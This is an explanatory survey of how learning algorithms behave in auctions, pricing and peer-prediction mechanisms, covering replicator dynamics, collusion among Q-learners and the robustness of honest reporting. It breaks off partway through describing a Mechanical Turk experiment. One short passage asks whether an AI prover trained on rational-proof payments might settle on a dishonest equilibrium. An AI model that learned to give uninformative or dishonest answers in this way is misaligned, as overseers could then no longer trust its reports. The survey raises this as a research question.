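# Learning agents in economic mechanisms and the equilibria they fail to reach

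## What equilibrium predicts and what a learning agent does

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into outcomes and payments. Examples include auctions, voting procedures and schemes that pay people to grade one another's work. The designer cannot see some of what participants know, such as how much a painting is worth to each bidder, and assumes that they will all act in their own interests. The designer therefore chooses payments that make honesty profitable, and proves that the desired outcome follows if participants play the equilibrium.

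The second-price auction is the standard example. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to one bidder. If the best rival bid is 6, any bid above 6 wins at a price of 6, for a profit of 4. If the best rival bid is 12, winning means paying 12, for a loss of 2. A bid of 10 wins exactly when winning is profitable, whatever the rivals bid, so the bidder gains nothing by bidding higher or lower.

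A person can follow that argument and act on it. Much of the software that now bids and sets prices learns by trial and error instead, and may not reach the same behavior. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, describe advertising platforms on which the advertiser enters a few figures and a learning agent then bids in a long series of auctions. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing. Such an agent adjusts to the payoffs it receives, and the existence of the designer's equilibrium does not guarantee that these adjustments will lead to it.

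### Equilibrium and incentives in one table

In the stag hunt, a classic game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. In each cell of this table, the first number is the payoff of the hunter who picks the row, and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
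| Hunts hare | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950, is a choice of strategy for every player such that nobody gains by changing alone. Both hunting stag is one, because a hunter who switches to hare drops from 5 to 4. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches to stag drops from 2 to 0. In a third, each hunter picks stag with probability 2/3. On average, stag then earns 5 × 2/3 = 10/3 and hare earns 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 10/3, so neither hunter has a reason to change the odds.

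In the two equilibria without randomising, incentives are strict: any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. An incentive is weak when the prescribed action never does worse than an alternative but may tie with it. The same distinction applies to dominance. A strategy is dominant if it is a best choice whatever the others do. The stag hunt has no dominant strategy, but raising the payoff from hunting stag alone can create one. If that payoff is 3 instead of 0, stag beats hare whatever the partner does, so stag is strictly dominant and both hunting stag is the only equilibrium. If it is 2, stag still beats hare when the partner hunts stag but ties with it when the partner hunts hare. Stag is then weakly dominant, and both hunting hare is still an equilibrium because a hunter who switches alone gets the same payoff.

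In truthful mechanisms, telling the truth is often only weakly dominant. In a second-price auction, for example, a bidder with value 10 who faces a rival bid of 6 earns 4 by bidding 7, 10 or 50. Bidding 10 is never worse than another bid, but an agent can't learn from these payoffs that it is better.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, and many games have several. The definition of equilibrium describes a resting point, but not how players reach it or which one they reach when there are several. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual defence of equilibrium as an informal argument that "the players will eventually get there". Checking that argument requires specifying how players change their strategies over time.

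### Three learning rules

The replicator equation models a large population that imitates success. Let x be the share of hunters who go for stag, and let hunters meet in random pairs. The share changes at the rate

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of stag − average payoff).

At x = 0.5, stag earns 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, hare earns 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and the average is 2.75. The share of stag hunters therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (2.5 − 2.75) = −0.125, and after half a unit of time it is about 0.44. Stag now earns 2.19 against an average of 2.57, the rate is −0.17, and another half unit brings the share to 0.35. The decline is self-reinforcing because each hunter who gives up on stag makes hunting stag less rewarding for the rest. From x = 0.8, stag earns 4 against an average of 3.92, so the share rises, to 0.83 after half a unit and 0.87 after another. The randomised equilibrium at x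 = 2/3 separates the starting points that lead to hare from those that lead to stag. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that outcome.

In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) worked out the basins for two hunters who each adjust their own probability of hunting stag. They found a quantity that stays constant along every path, which let them draw the border between the basins exactly. If one hunter starts at 90% stag, both end up hunting stag if the other starts at 36%, but hare if the other starts at 35%. Of all pairs of starting points, 73.6% lead to hare and the rest to stag, even though stag pays both hunters more than twice as much.

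The equation also shows that a weak incentive slows learning. Suppose only 1% of the population hunts stag. In the strictly dominant version of the table, stag's advantage over hare is always 1, so its share grows at 0.01 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.01 per unit of time. In the weakly dominant version, stag does better only when it meets another stag hunter, so its advantage is x, here 0.01, and its share grows a hundred times more slowly. Stag still takes over eventually from any positive share, but its advantage nearly vanishes when almost everyone hunts hare. If nobody hunts stag, its share stays at zero because there is nobody to imitate.

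Multiplicative weights is a rule for a single player. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace its repeated rediscovery across game theory, machine learning and optimisation. The player keeps a weight for each action and picks actions with probability proportional to weight. After each round every weight changes by

new weight = old weight × exp(η × payoff of that action),

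where η is a small number that sets the speed. Divide the stag hunt payoffs by 5 so that they run from 0 to 1, set η to 0.5 and start both weights at 1. In round one the partner hunts hare. Stag would have earned 0 and hare 0.4, so the weights become 1 and 1.22, and the probability of stag falls from 50% to 45%. A second hare from the partner takes it to 40%. In round three the partner hunts stag, stag's payoff is 1 against hare's 0.8, and the probability recovers to 43%. Milionis and colleagues describe the rule as the discrete-time analogue of the replicator equation.

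The rule updates both weights in each round, including the weight of the action the player did not take, so it requires counterfactual feedback, meaning information on what the other actions would have earned. In the weakly dominant version of the table, if the partner hunted hare, the rule would multiply both weights by the same factor and the probabilities would not change.

Q-learning does without counterfactual feedback. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action a in each state s, where a state might be the prices that all sellers charged last time. After taking an action it changes that one entry:

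new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × best Q in the next state].

The learning rate α sets how much new experience changes the old estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future rewards count. With a small probability ε the algorithm explores by choosing an action at random, and otherwise it plays the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a Q-learning hunter has one state, α = 0.5, δ = 0 and initial estimates of 4 for stag and 3 for hare. In the first round it hunts stag while its partner hunts hare. The payoff is 0, so the stag estimate drops to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Hare now has the higher estimate, so the hunter switches to hare, earns 2, and lowers the hare estimate to 2.5. In the third round the partner hunts stag. The hunter earns 4 from hare, and the hare estimate rises to 3.25. Stag would have earned 5 in that round, but its estimate stays at 2 because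 the hunter did not try it. After one failed stag hunt, the hunter will choose stag again only if it explores.

### What the rules guarantee

Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to the true values, and so to find the best policy, if the environment's probabilities stay fixed, every action in every state keeps being tried, and exploration and the learning rate decrease on a suitable schedule. Under these conditions, it finds the best reply to opponents who do not change their strategy. The guarantee does not extend to opponents who are also learning, because their strategies change. Calvano and colleagues write that there is no guarantee in advance that several Q-learners will settle on a stable outcome, let alone an equilibrium.

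How much this matters varies by game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports an experiment by Hu and Wellman on a grid game with a single equilibrium. Independent Q-learners converged in 20% of trials, while a variant that observes everyone's rewards and computes an equilibrium at each step converged in all of them. In Rawat's own simulation of two sellers with no memory of past prices, plain Q-learners settled near the equilibrium price. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives a theorem by Leslie and Collins that a smoothed form of Q-learning converges close to equilibrium when two players have either exactly opposed or identical payoffs, if its estimates stay bounded.

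Multiplicative weights limits a player's expected regret against any opponent, including a hostile one. Regret is the total payoff of the best single fixed action in hindsight, minus the total the player earned. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round shrinks to zero or below as play continues. The bound stated by Arora and colleagues implies that a well-chosen η keeps expected regret per round below about 2 × √(ln n / T) for n actions and T rounds, with payoffs between −1 and 1. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is under 0.02.

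When every player is a no-regret learner, the record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions of play from which nobody gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, illustrates them with a traffic light. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and if both go, each gets −5. The light picks one of the two drivers to go, with equal probability. If the other driver obeys the light, obeying it gets a driver 0.5 on average, always stopping gets 0, and always going gets −2, the average of 1 and −5. Neither driver therefore gains by committing to one action, so obeying the light is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because drivers who randomise independently can't ensure that exactly one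 of them goes.

Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the broader concept can restrict play much less. Barakat notes that in some games it allows distributions that put all their probability on strictly dominated strategies. The guarantee also covers only the long-run distribution of play, and play from one round to the next may never settle. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) finds chaotic play in very small games even among learners that meet a stricter regret standard.

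*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) restates a 2003 result by Hart and Mas-Colell. If each player sees only their own payoffs and the history of play, no learning rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in all games, even those with a single equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which every rule without memory or randomness fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium from some starting points.

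Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof depends heavily on numerical coincidences in the game's payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. Without them, a rule can succeed trivially by computing an equilibrium and moving straight to it. But as far as anyone knows, computing an equilibrium is infeasible in large games. They conjecture that every rule that always succeeds has steps too hard to compute, and nobody has produced a counterexample in seven decades of attempts. These results concern all games at once, so they leave open what happens in any particular mechanism.

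### Three ways to miss the prediction

Learners can reach a different equilibrium from the one predicted. In a stag hunt, two hunters who both settle on hare are at an equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching to stag alone. Peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports with one another's, has the same problem, and so does the second-price auction. If one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5, it is an equilibrium for the first to bid 0.9 and the second to bid 0.1. The bidder with the higher value still wins, but pays 0.1 instead of the 0.5 that truthful bids would have set.

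Learners can also reach an equilibrium of the repeated game when the designer was thinking of only one round. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per round at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 once, and then both charge a low price and earn 5 per round from then on. Undercutting is more profitable in a single round, but over many rounds the seller gains 5 now and loses 5 in every later round. A seller who values the next round at more than half of this one therefore does better to keep the price high. More generally, by the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

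Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, extended this to learners with limited memory. They proved that Q-learners who start close enough to a strict equilibrium of the repeated game will, with high probability, stay with it. Strictness matters because it prevents small errors in the learners' estimates from making a deviation look attractive. The result does not give the probability that learners who start elsewhere will reach the equilibrium.

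Finally, learners can fail to reach any equilibrium. Their play may keep changing, as in a simulation by Kolumbus and Nisan in which two equally matched bidders competed for two advertising slots and their bids never settled. Play may also settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium, as it would for the Q-learning hunter if it stopped exploring while its estimate of the payoff from hunting stag was still too low. When sellers settle this way, the result can look to an outside observer just like an equilibrium of the repeated game, because prices are high and steady in both cases. Calvano and colleagues distinguish the two by checking whether a seller could earn more by changing only its own strategy.

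Some proposals for training AI systems, including rational proofs, rely on the same kind of theorem. In a rational proof, a weak verifier sets payments that make an honest answer the most profitable one for a stronger prover. If training adjusts the prover by trial and error on those payments, will the prover reach the honest equilibrium or miss it in one of these ways?

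## Peer prediction in a population that imitates success

Online courses can enrol tens of thousands of students, too many for the staff to grade, so many platforms ask students to grade one another's essays. A student can save time by handing out marks without reading, and the platform can't check the marks because it doesn't have the correct ones. Restaurant ratings, product reviews and image labels pose the same problem. Peer prediction is meant to solve it by basing payments on comparisons between reports.

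Peer prediction relies on correlation between what participants observe. Two people who read the same strong essay will probably both think it strong, so a designer can choose payments that make honesty an equilibrium. In the simpler mechanisms, though, participants can earn more if they all give the same report without reading anything. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports don't depend on what anyone observed. In *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016) asked which equilibrium a learning population would reach. They ran the replicator equation on seven mechanisms and used the truthful equilibrium's basin of attraction to measure how robust honesty is in each.

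### Output agreement

Output agreement, the simplest of the seven, pays a participant 1 if their report matches another person's on the same task, and 0 otherwise. The ESP Game, which collected labels for images, rewarded its players this way.

W2a, one of the study's test worlds, has two equally likely types of task, say weak and strong essays. A grader who reads a weak essay gets signal 0 with probability 0.8 and signal 1 with probability 0.2. For a strong essay, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Two honest graders therefore both report 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.425 and both report 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.325, so they agree 75% of the time. An honest grader reports 1 55% of the time, so a grader who plays "always 1" matches an honest peer at that rate. Shnayder and colleagues plot the dynamics in this world but don't print the payoffs, so the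 table and thresholds that follow are calculated from their model.

| | Honest peer | Peer who always reports 0 | Peer who always reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Always 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

The largest number in each column is on the diagonal, so honesty and each constant report are strict equilibria. The constant reports pay more and don't require reading an essay.

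If a share x of graders is honest and the rest always report 1, honest graders earn 0.75x + 0.55(1 − x) and the others earn 0.55x + (1 − x). The two are equal at x = 0.45/0.65, or about 69%. Honesty spreads above that share and dies out below it. At 60% honest, honest graders earn 0.67 and the others 0.73, so the population ends up reporting 1 for everything even though most graders started out honest. If the dishonest graders always report 0 instead, the threshold is about 65%.

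When all three strategies are present, honesty can grow at first and later decline. If 20% of graders start out honest and 40% use each constant report, honest graders earn 0.55, compared with 0.51 for always reporting 1 and 0.49 for always reporting 0, so the honest share rises. But "always 1" also gains on "always 0", and the more uniform the constant reporters become, the more a grader earns by joining them. The honest share peaks at a little under 30% and then falls towards zero.

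### Paying for a forecast

Output agreement has a truthful equilibrium only if an agent who sees any given signal believes a peer most likely saw the same one. This condition fails when one signal is rare. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give the example of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, where a good one satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 54%, so a dissatisfied buyer who is paid for matching should report satisfaction.

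Their mechanism turns each report into a forecast of another person's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating their true beliefs. In the example, a report of dissatisfaction becomes a forecast of 54% that the other buyer is satisfied, and a report of satisfaction becomes a forecast of 71%. The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the forecast probability of the other buyer's actual report. If that buyer is honest, the dissatisfied buyer expects 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 from an honest report and −0.75 from a false one. Honesty is a strict equilibrium even though the dissatisfied buyer's honest report will probably not match the other buyer's.

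Buyers still earn more if they all report satisfaction regardless of their experience (ln 0.71 = −0.34 each) than if they all report honestly (−0.63 on average). In the replicator study, when the world was biased towards one signal, most starting points under this mechanism led to everyone reporting 0 or everyone reporting 1. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) modifies the method for two signals so that truth generally pays more than any other equilibrium. That helps if participants can compare equilibria and agree on the best one. But a population that imitates success responds only to payoffs at its current mix of strategies, and in the stag hunt most starting points led to the lower-paying equilibrium.

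### Rewarding all but one

Jurca and Faltings, in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009), explain why agents can always earn more by coordinating on a lie when a mechanism compares each report with only one peer's. In their example, customers report on a plumber, and the mechanism pays $2.62 for a negative report that matches another customer's and $1.54 for a matching positive one. Honest customers average about $1.40 because they sometimes disagree. If they all report negatively whatever happened, each gets $2.62.

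Their own design compares a report with several others and pays if it agrees with all but one. With three peers, a report of 1 earns a prize if exactly two peers also reported 1, and a report of 0 earns one if exactly two reported 0. A report that matches all three peers earns nothing, while one that contradicts all three earns a small amount ε. Everyone reporting 1 is therefore not an equilibrium, because a participant who switched to 0 would earn ε. The design needs at least four participants, because with fewer there aren't enough different patterns of peer reports to reward honesty without also rewarding unanimity.

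When Shnayder and colleagues ran this mechanism, all-0 and all-1 were indeed not equilibria, but the population was drawn to points very close to them. Suppose nearly everyone always reports 1 and a small share p always reports 0. Three random peers include exactly one 0 with probability of about 3p, so "always 1" earns about 3p times the prize, while "always 0" earns about ε. The share p therefore grows when it is below ε/(3 × prize) and shrinks when it is above. With ε at a hundredth of the prize, the population settles with about one agent in 300 always reporting 0, and the reports are nearly worthless.

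Jurca and Faltings limited their proof to pure strategies, in which nobody randomises, because they thought randomised strategies were too complicated to occur in practice. But a population can reproduce a randomised strategy without anyone randomising if different people stick to different fixed reports.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

A 2013 mechanism by Dasgupta and Ghosh has each participant report on several tasks. It pays two participants for agreeing on a shared task and subtracts the rate at which their reports agree on different tasks. In W2a, two honest graders agree on the same essay 75% of the time and on unrelated essays with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so each earns 0.75 − 0.505 = 0.245. Two graders who always report 1 agree on everything and earn 1 − 1 = 0. A grader who always reports 1 and is paired with an honest grader earns 0.55 − 0.55 = 0.

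If a share x of the population is honest, honesty earns 0.245x and a constant report earns 0, again calculated from the model. Honesty therefore earns more at any share above zero, and the trap disappears. Shnayder and colleagues confirmed that in every two-signal world with positively correlated signals, the basin of the truthful equilibrium covers the whole space of starting points.

Honesty can still spread slowly. An honest agent earns nothing extra when paired with a peer who ignores the essay, so the advantage of honesty shrinks as honest peers become rarer, as it did for the weakly dominant stag hunter. In W2a, a population that starts 10% honest takes about 42 units of time to reach 50%, and one that starts 1% honest takes about 420.

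Like the replicator study, the calculation also assumes that reading takes no effort. If reading an essay takes a grader effort equivalent to a payment of 0.05, honesty earns a net 0.245x − 0.05 and loses to a constant report whenever fewer than about 20% are honest. Multiplying all payments by ten lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no increase in payments removes it entirely.

With more than two signals, exact agreement is no longer the right thing to reward. In another test world, W3b, signals 0 and 1 are hard to tell apart and signal 2 is distinct. If the mechanism pays only for exact matches, graders can match more often by reporting 0 for both similar signals. Calculated from the world's probabilities, this merging earns 0.235 when everyone does it, while universal honesty earns 0.179. Honesty is still a strict equilibrium, but barely, and it grows against merging only if its share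 exceeds 95%. In the simulations, the population moved to merging from almost every starting mix.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduced correlated agreement, which counts two reports as matching if one signal makes the other more likely than usual. In W3b, a 0 and a 1 therefore match. As before, the mechanism subtracts the matches expected on unrelated tasks. With two positively correlated signals, the rule is identical to Dasgupta and Ghosh's. A constant report earns exactly 0 with any number of signals, because it contains no information about the tasks and so matches a peer's report no more often on a shared task than on an unrelated one.

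In W3b, merging no longer brings a gain. A grader who reports 0 for both similar signals earns the same as an honest one, whatever the peers do. The incentive to distinguish the two signals is therefore weak, and the replicator equation by itself would leave the ratio of honest graders to merging ones unchanged. Shnayder and colleagues broke such ties by subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff of strategies that use the signal but misreport it. They reasoned that honesty is simpler once someone has made the effort to read. With that penalty, the population converged to truthful reporting.

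### The truth serum and the number of peers

The logarithmic peer truth serum, a 2015 mechanism by Radanovic and Faltings, rewards reports that are surprisingly common. It takes the share of peers on the same task who gave the same report as the participant, divides it by that report's share of all reports across all tasks, and pays the logarithm of the result. If 80% of the graders of one essay report 0 but only 45% of all reports are 0, a 0 on that essay earns ln(0.8/0.45) = 0.58. If everyone always reports 1, both shares are 100% and the payment is ln 1 = 0.

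With unlimited peers per task, this mechanism did as well as Dasgupta and Ghosh's in the two-signal worlds. With three, eight or sixteen, the basin of truth was much smaller, because the logarithm curves so that a low share reduces the score more than an equally high one raises it. Suppose the true share of peers who agree is two thirds, but small samples show one third half the time and 100% the other half. The average of the logarithms is −0.55, but the logarithm of the average is −0.41. Honest graders bear this loss because the reports on their essays vary. In an almost unanimous population, reports hardly vary, so constant reporters lose almost nothing. Even with sixteen peers, the population still moved to constant reports once enough of it agreed. In online courses, three to five students usually assess each submission.

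### The 104 grading questions

To test the mechanisms in realistic settings, Shnayder and colleagues used 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. Nine questions had two possible marks, 67 had three, 25 had four, and three had five. They fitted a separate model of types and signals to each question. For each model and mechanism, they drew 100 random starting populations and counted how many converged to truthful reporting. The available strategies included honest reporting, constant reports, merging neighbouring marks, and shifting every mark up or down by one. The paper presents the resulting basin sizes as box plots and ranks the mechanisms in words.

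| Mechanism | What it rewards | Basin of truth across the course models |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Matching a peer | Small; other outcomes attract the population |
| Scoring-rule method | Forecasting a peer's report | Small; other outcomes attract the population |
| Jurca and Faltings's design | Matching all but one peer | Not run, because it handles only two signals |
| Truth serum, unlimited peers | Reports more common on this task than overall | Among the two most robust |
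| Truth serum, three peers | The same | Smaller than with unlimited peers |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, extended to more signals | Exact matches beyond chance | Anywhere from small to large, depending on the question |
| Correlated agreement | Correlated reports beyond chance | Among the two most robust |

The wide spread for exact matching has the same cause as its failure in W3b. *Informed Truthfulness* analysed the same assessments and found signals distinct enough for exact matching to make honesty the best-paid strategy in only about a third of the three-mark questions, and in none with four or five marks. Graders of the same work often give neighbouring marks, so a grader who thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5 has reason to expect that a peer will give it 3.

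The basin sizes also depend on how the starting populations were drawn. A three-mark question had eight strategies, and every mix of them was equally likely to be drawn. On average only an eighth of the population began honest, and fewer than one start in a hundred had an honest majority. The test therefore mostly measures whether honesty can spread from a minority. A much larger share of course participants may begin honest, in which case output agreement would do better than its basin suggests. Under correlated agreement, one run in W3b with all eight strategies reached truth although few participants were honest at the start.

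### What the simulations leave out

The good result for correlated agreement depends partly on the tie-break. In roughly half of the 104 models, *Informed Truthfulness* found signals that the mechanism can't distinguish, so some misreport earns as much as honesty. Where the strategy list included such a misreport, the tiny cost used to break ties decided the outcome. Without that cost, the population could have settled on less informative reports, though constant reports would still have lost.

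The choice of strategies also matters in other ways. In one three-signal world, truth had a large basin against merging but a smaller one against strategies that shift every mark up or down. The truth serum with three peers took a lot of computation to simulate and was tested against only five strategies, which makes its result look better than it should. None of the strategies tested had graders base their marks on the wrong feature of the task, such as an essay's length. Judging length takes less effort than judging reasoning and might produce more agreement. *Informed Truthfulness* acknowledges that correlated agreement deters this only if the intended signal yields a higher expected payment than any such substitute.

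The models also treat the students' marks as their true signals, although nobody paid the students for honesty. The replicator equation assumes the same tasks in every round and tracks average payoffs in an infinite population, which removes the effect of luck, but an individual's earnings vary widely by chance. In W2a, if the mechanism checks one unrelated pair of essays for each shared one, an honest grader among honest peers earns 1, 0 or −1 per essay. The average is 0.245 and the standard deviation about 0.66, so it takes some 30 essays for the average to be two standard errors above zero. Shnayder and colleagues called for tests with more complex models of learning and with real people.

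*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) drops the assumption that a grader sees only a 0 or a 1. Instead, each grader forms an impression on a continuous scale and reports "high" if it exceeds a threshold. A grader is honest if they use the threshold the designer announced. Impressions follow a bell curve centred on 0 and are partly shared between graders and partly individual.

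Suppose the designer announces a threshold of 0.1 under output agreement. A grader whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but expects a peer to do so with a probability of only about 48%, so "low" pays better. As graders near the line switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, where the same reasoning applies, and it keeps rising until everyone reports "low". A threshold below 0 falls in the same way until everyone reports "high". Only a threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, and any error, however small, starts the drift. In this model, the truthful basin of output agreement shrinks from a modest region to a single point. Frongillo and colleagues, however, found stable, informative thresholds when impressions fall into well-separated clusters, which is close to the original two-signal model.

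Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works better because the population moves to 0 from any finite starting threshold and stays there, so the reports remain informative. But a teacher who announces a stricter standard can't maintain it, because graders drift back to labelling half of all essays "high". To fix this, Frongillo and colleagues propose running correlated agreement with three or more possible marks and letting the teacher decide afterwards which of them count as "high". With three marks and fairly precise impressions, for example, the lines between marks settle at about −0.5 and 0.5. The teacher can't move these lines but can choose which of them separates "high" from "low".

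## Peer prediction with individual learners and with paid workers

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) replaced the infinite population with two individual learners in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. They asked whether these learners become honest under correlated agreement, which is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule when there are two signals.

### Two learners with four options

In each round, Alice and Bob look at the same new task, and each receives a signal of 0 or 1. Their signals are positively correlated, and tasks in different rounds are unrelated. Each agent has four options: report the signal (truth), report its opposite (flip), always report 1, or always report 0. Alice earns 1 if her report matches Bob's current report and loses 1 if it matches his report from the previous round. Suppose Bob reported 0 in the previous round and reports 1 now, and Alice's signal is 1.

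| Alice's option | Her report | Matches Bob now | Matches Bob's last report | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| Flip | 0 | no | yes | −1 |
| Always 1 | 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 | no | yes | −1 |

If Bob had repeated his last report, every option would have earned 0. "Always 1" therefore gains 1 when Bob switches from 0 to 1 and loses 1 when he switches back, so its running total stays between −1 and 1. The running total for "always 0" stays in the same range. Truth and flip always earn opposite amounts. In W2a, the world of weak and strong essays, truth gains an average of 0.245 per round if Bob is honest and loses 0.245 if he flips.

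### No regret without honesty

Suppose Alice and Bob both always report 1. After the first round, Bob's current and previous reports are always the same, so every option, including truthful reporting, earns Alice 0. She has no regret, and neither does Bob. Alice can also protect herself against other partners by reporting 1 until her partner reports 0, then switching to a well-tuned multiplicative weights rule. Her regret per round then shrinks to zero against any partner, but two agents who both use this strategy never report anything informative.

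Other mechanisms, such as Jurca and Faltings's, penalise constant reports. But Feng and colleagues proved that changing the payments cannot solve the problem. For every mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, there is a pair of algorithms that never become truthful when they play each other, even though both have vanishing regret.

Their proof divides time into longer and longer blocks. Before each block, both agents make up a list of signals with the same frequencies as real ones. Each then commits to reporting the made-up signals, flipping them, or giving a constant report, and uses the payments from earlier blocks to learn which works best. Real signals would earn Alice no more than made-up ones, because Bob committed to his reports in advance and they are unrelated to the tasks. This argument may not hold for payments that compare reports across two blocks,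 but those become a negligible fraction of all payments as the blocks grow.

### Learners that follow their running totals

The positive result covers a narrower family of learners. After each round, Alice works out what each of the four options would have earned against Bob's actual reports and adds these amounts to four running totals. Her next choice depends only on the totals. She has no built-in preference among the options, never gives an option a lower probability than one with a smaller total, and almost always chooses the leading option once its lead is large. Multiplicative weights with a fixed η meets these conditions. So does follow the leader, which picks the option with the highest total, even though it can have large regret in other games.

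Feng and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, two such learners end up either both telling the truth or both flipping. Once both have earned a lot by telling the truth, each does so more often, which makes telling the truth more profitable for the other. If η = 1 and Alice's totals are 5 for truth, −5 for flip, and 1 and −1 for the two constant reports, she tells the truth 98% of the time.

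The proof has to show that the agents eventually get into this position, and it distinguishes three situations:

- **Opposed.** Alice has a large total for truth and Bob has one for flip. In W2a, each then loses about 0.245 per round on their favourite option, so these leads can't last.
- **Intermediate.** The constant reports never accumulate more than 1, and the totals for truth and flip cancel out. Whichever of the two is not negative therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of being chosen. A lucky run of signals and choices can then give both agents a large total for the same option.
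- **Aligned.** Both agents favour truth, or both favour flip, and their totals tend to grow. They may still lose their leads through bad luck, but the chance of this shrinks as the leads grow. If it happens, they will eventually get another lucky run.

The theorem gives no practical limit on how long this takes. In W2a, the proof guarantees only that a lucky run has probability at least 1/128 raised to a power above 8,000, although real learners may be much faster.

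The version published in 2022 also had a gap, which Sergey Alexeev found. The agents' probability of choosing the shared option approached 1, but they could still have chosen other options infinitely often. The corrected theorem requires the probability of choosing any other option to fall fast enough as the lead grows. Multiplicative weights meets this requirement because that probability shrinks exponentially.

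Flipping counts as success because the payments depend only on whether reports match, and two flippers match exactly as often as two honest agents. Learners with no initial preference are therefore about as likely to end up flipping as telling the truth. A designer who knows which signal is more common can distinguish the two, since in W2a honest agents report signal 1 in 55% of cases and flippers in 45%. With many separate pairs, however, some may settle on truth and others on flipping, and the designer would have to decode each pair's reports before combining them.

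The theorem covers only pairs of agents and two signals, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether any mechanism can guarantee the same for more signals. It also requires counterfactual feedback, so it does not cover a learner that updates only the option it tried. Like the replicator study, it assumes that looking at the task takes no effort. If looking does take effort and Bob always reports 1, the constant reports can build up a large lead over truth, and the proof relies on such a lead being impossible.

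Feng and colleagues also simulated seven algorithms, each in 400 runs of 800 rounds. One was ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the highest total but explores with probability ε. The theorem doesn't cover it because ε fell over time. The fall was so quick that an agent would explore less than twice per run on average. In some comparisons, agents settled on a shared option more often when their algorithm explored less, but reducing exploration further did not always help.

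These simulations are weak evidence that agents learn to report honestly. A pair counts as settled if both agents finish on the same option, even if that option is "always 1". The simulated signals were also less correlated than the theorem assumes, so an honest pair earned only 0.08 per round.

### The candy experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to peer prediction. In the main experiment, 1,988 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, played 861 games. Players took the role of children collecting sweets from a house, without knowing which of two types it was. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type of house and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and then reported its kind to a clown. The instructions made clear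 that players could claim either kind.

The same group played together for 20 rounds, or 30 in one version. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' past claims. Each received $1 plus their average reward per round. Four versions used payments from Jurca and Faltings's family of mechanisms, and a fifth paid a flat amount to people who played alone.

| Reward per round | Group size | Average if all are honest | Outcome |
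|---|---|---|---|
| For matching one peer: $1.50 on M&M's, $1.20 on gummy bears | 3 | $0.91 | About 46% of games ended with everyone always claiming M&M's, and about 5% with everyone honest |
| For matching one peer: $1.50 on either | 3 | $0.98 | 36% ended with everyone always claiming gummy bears, and under 4% with everyone honest |
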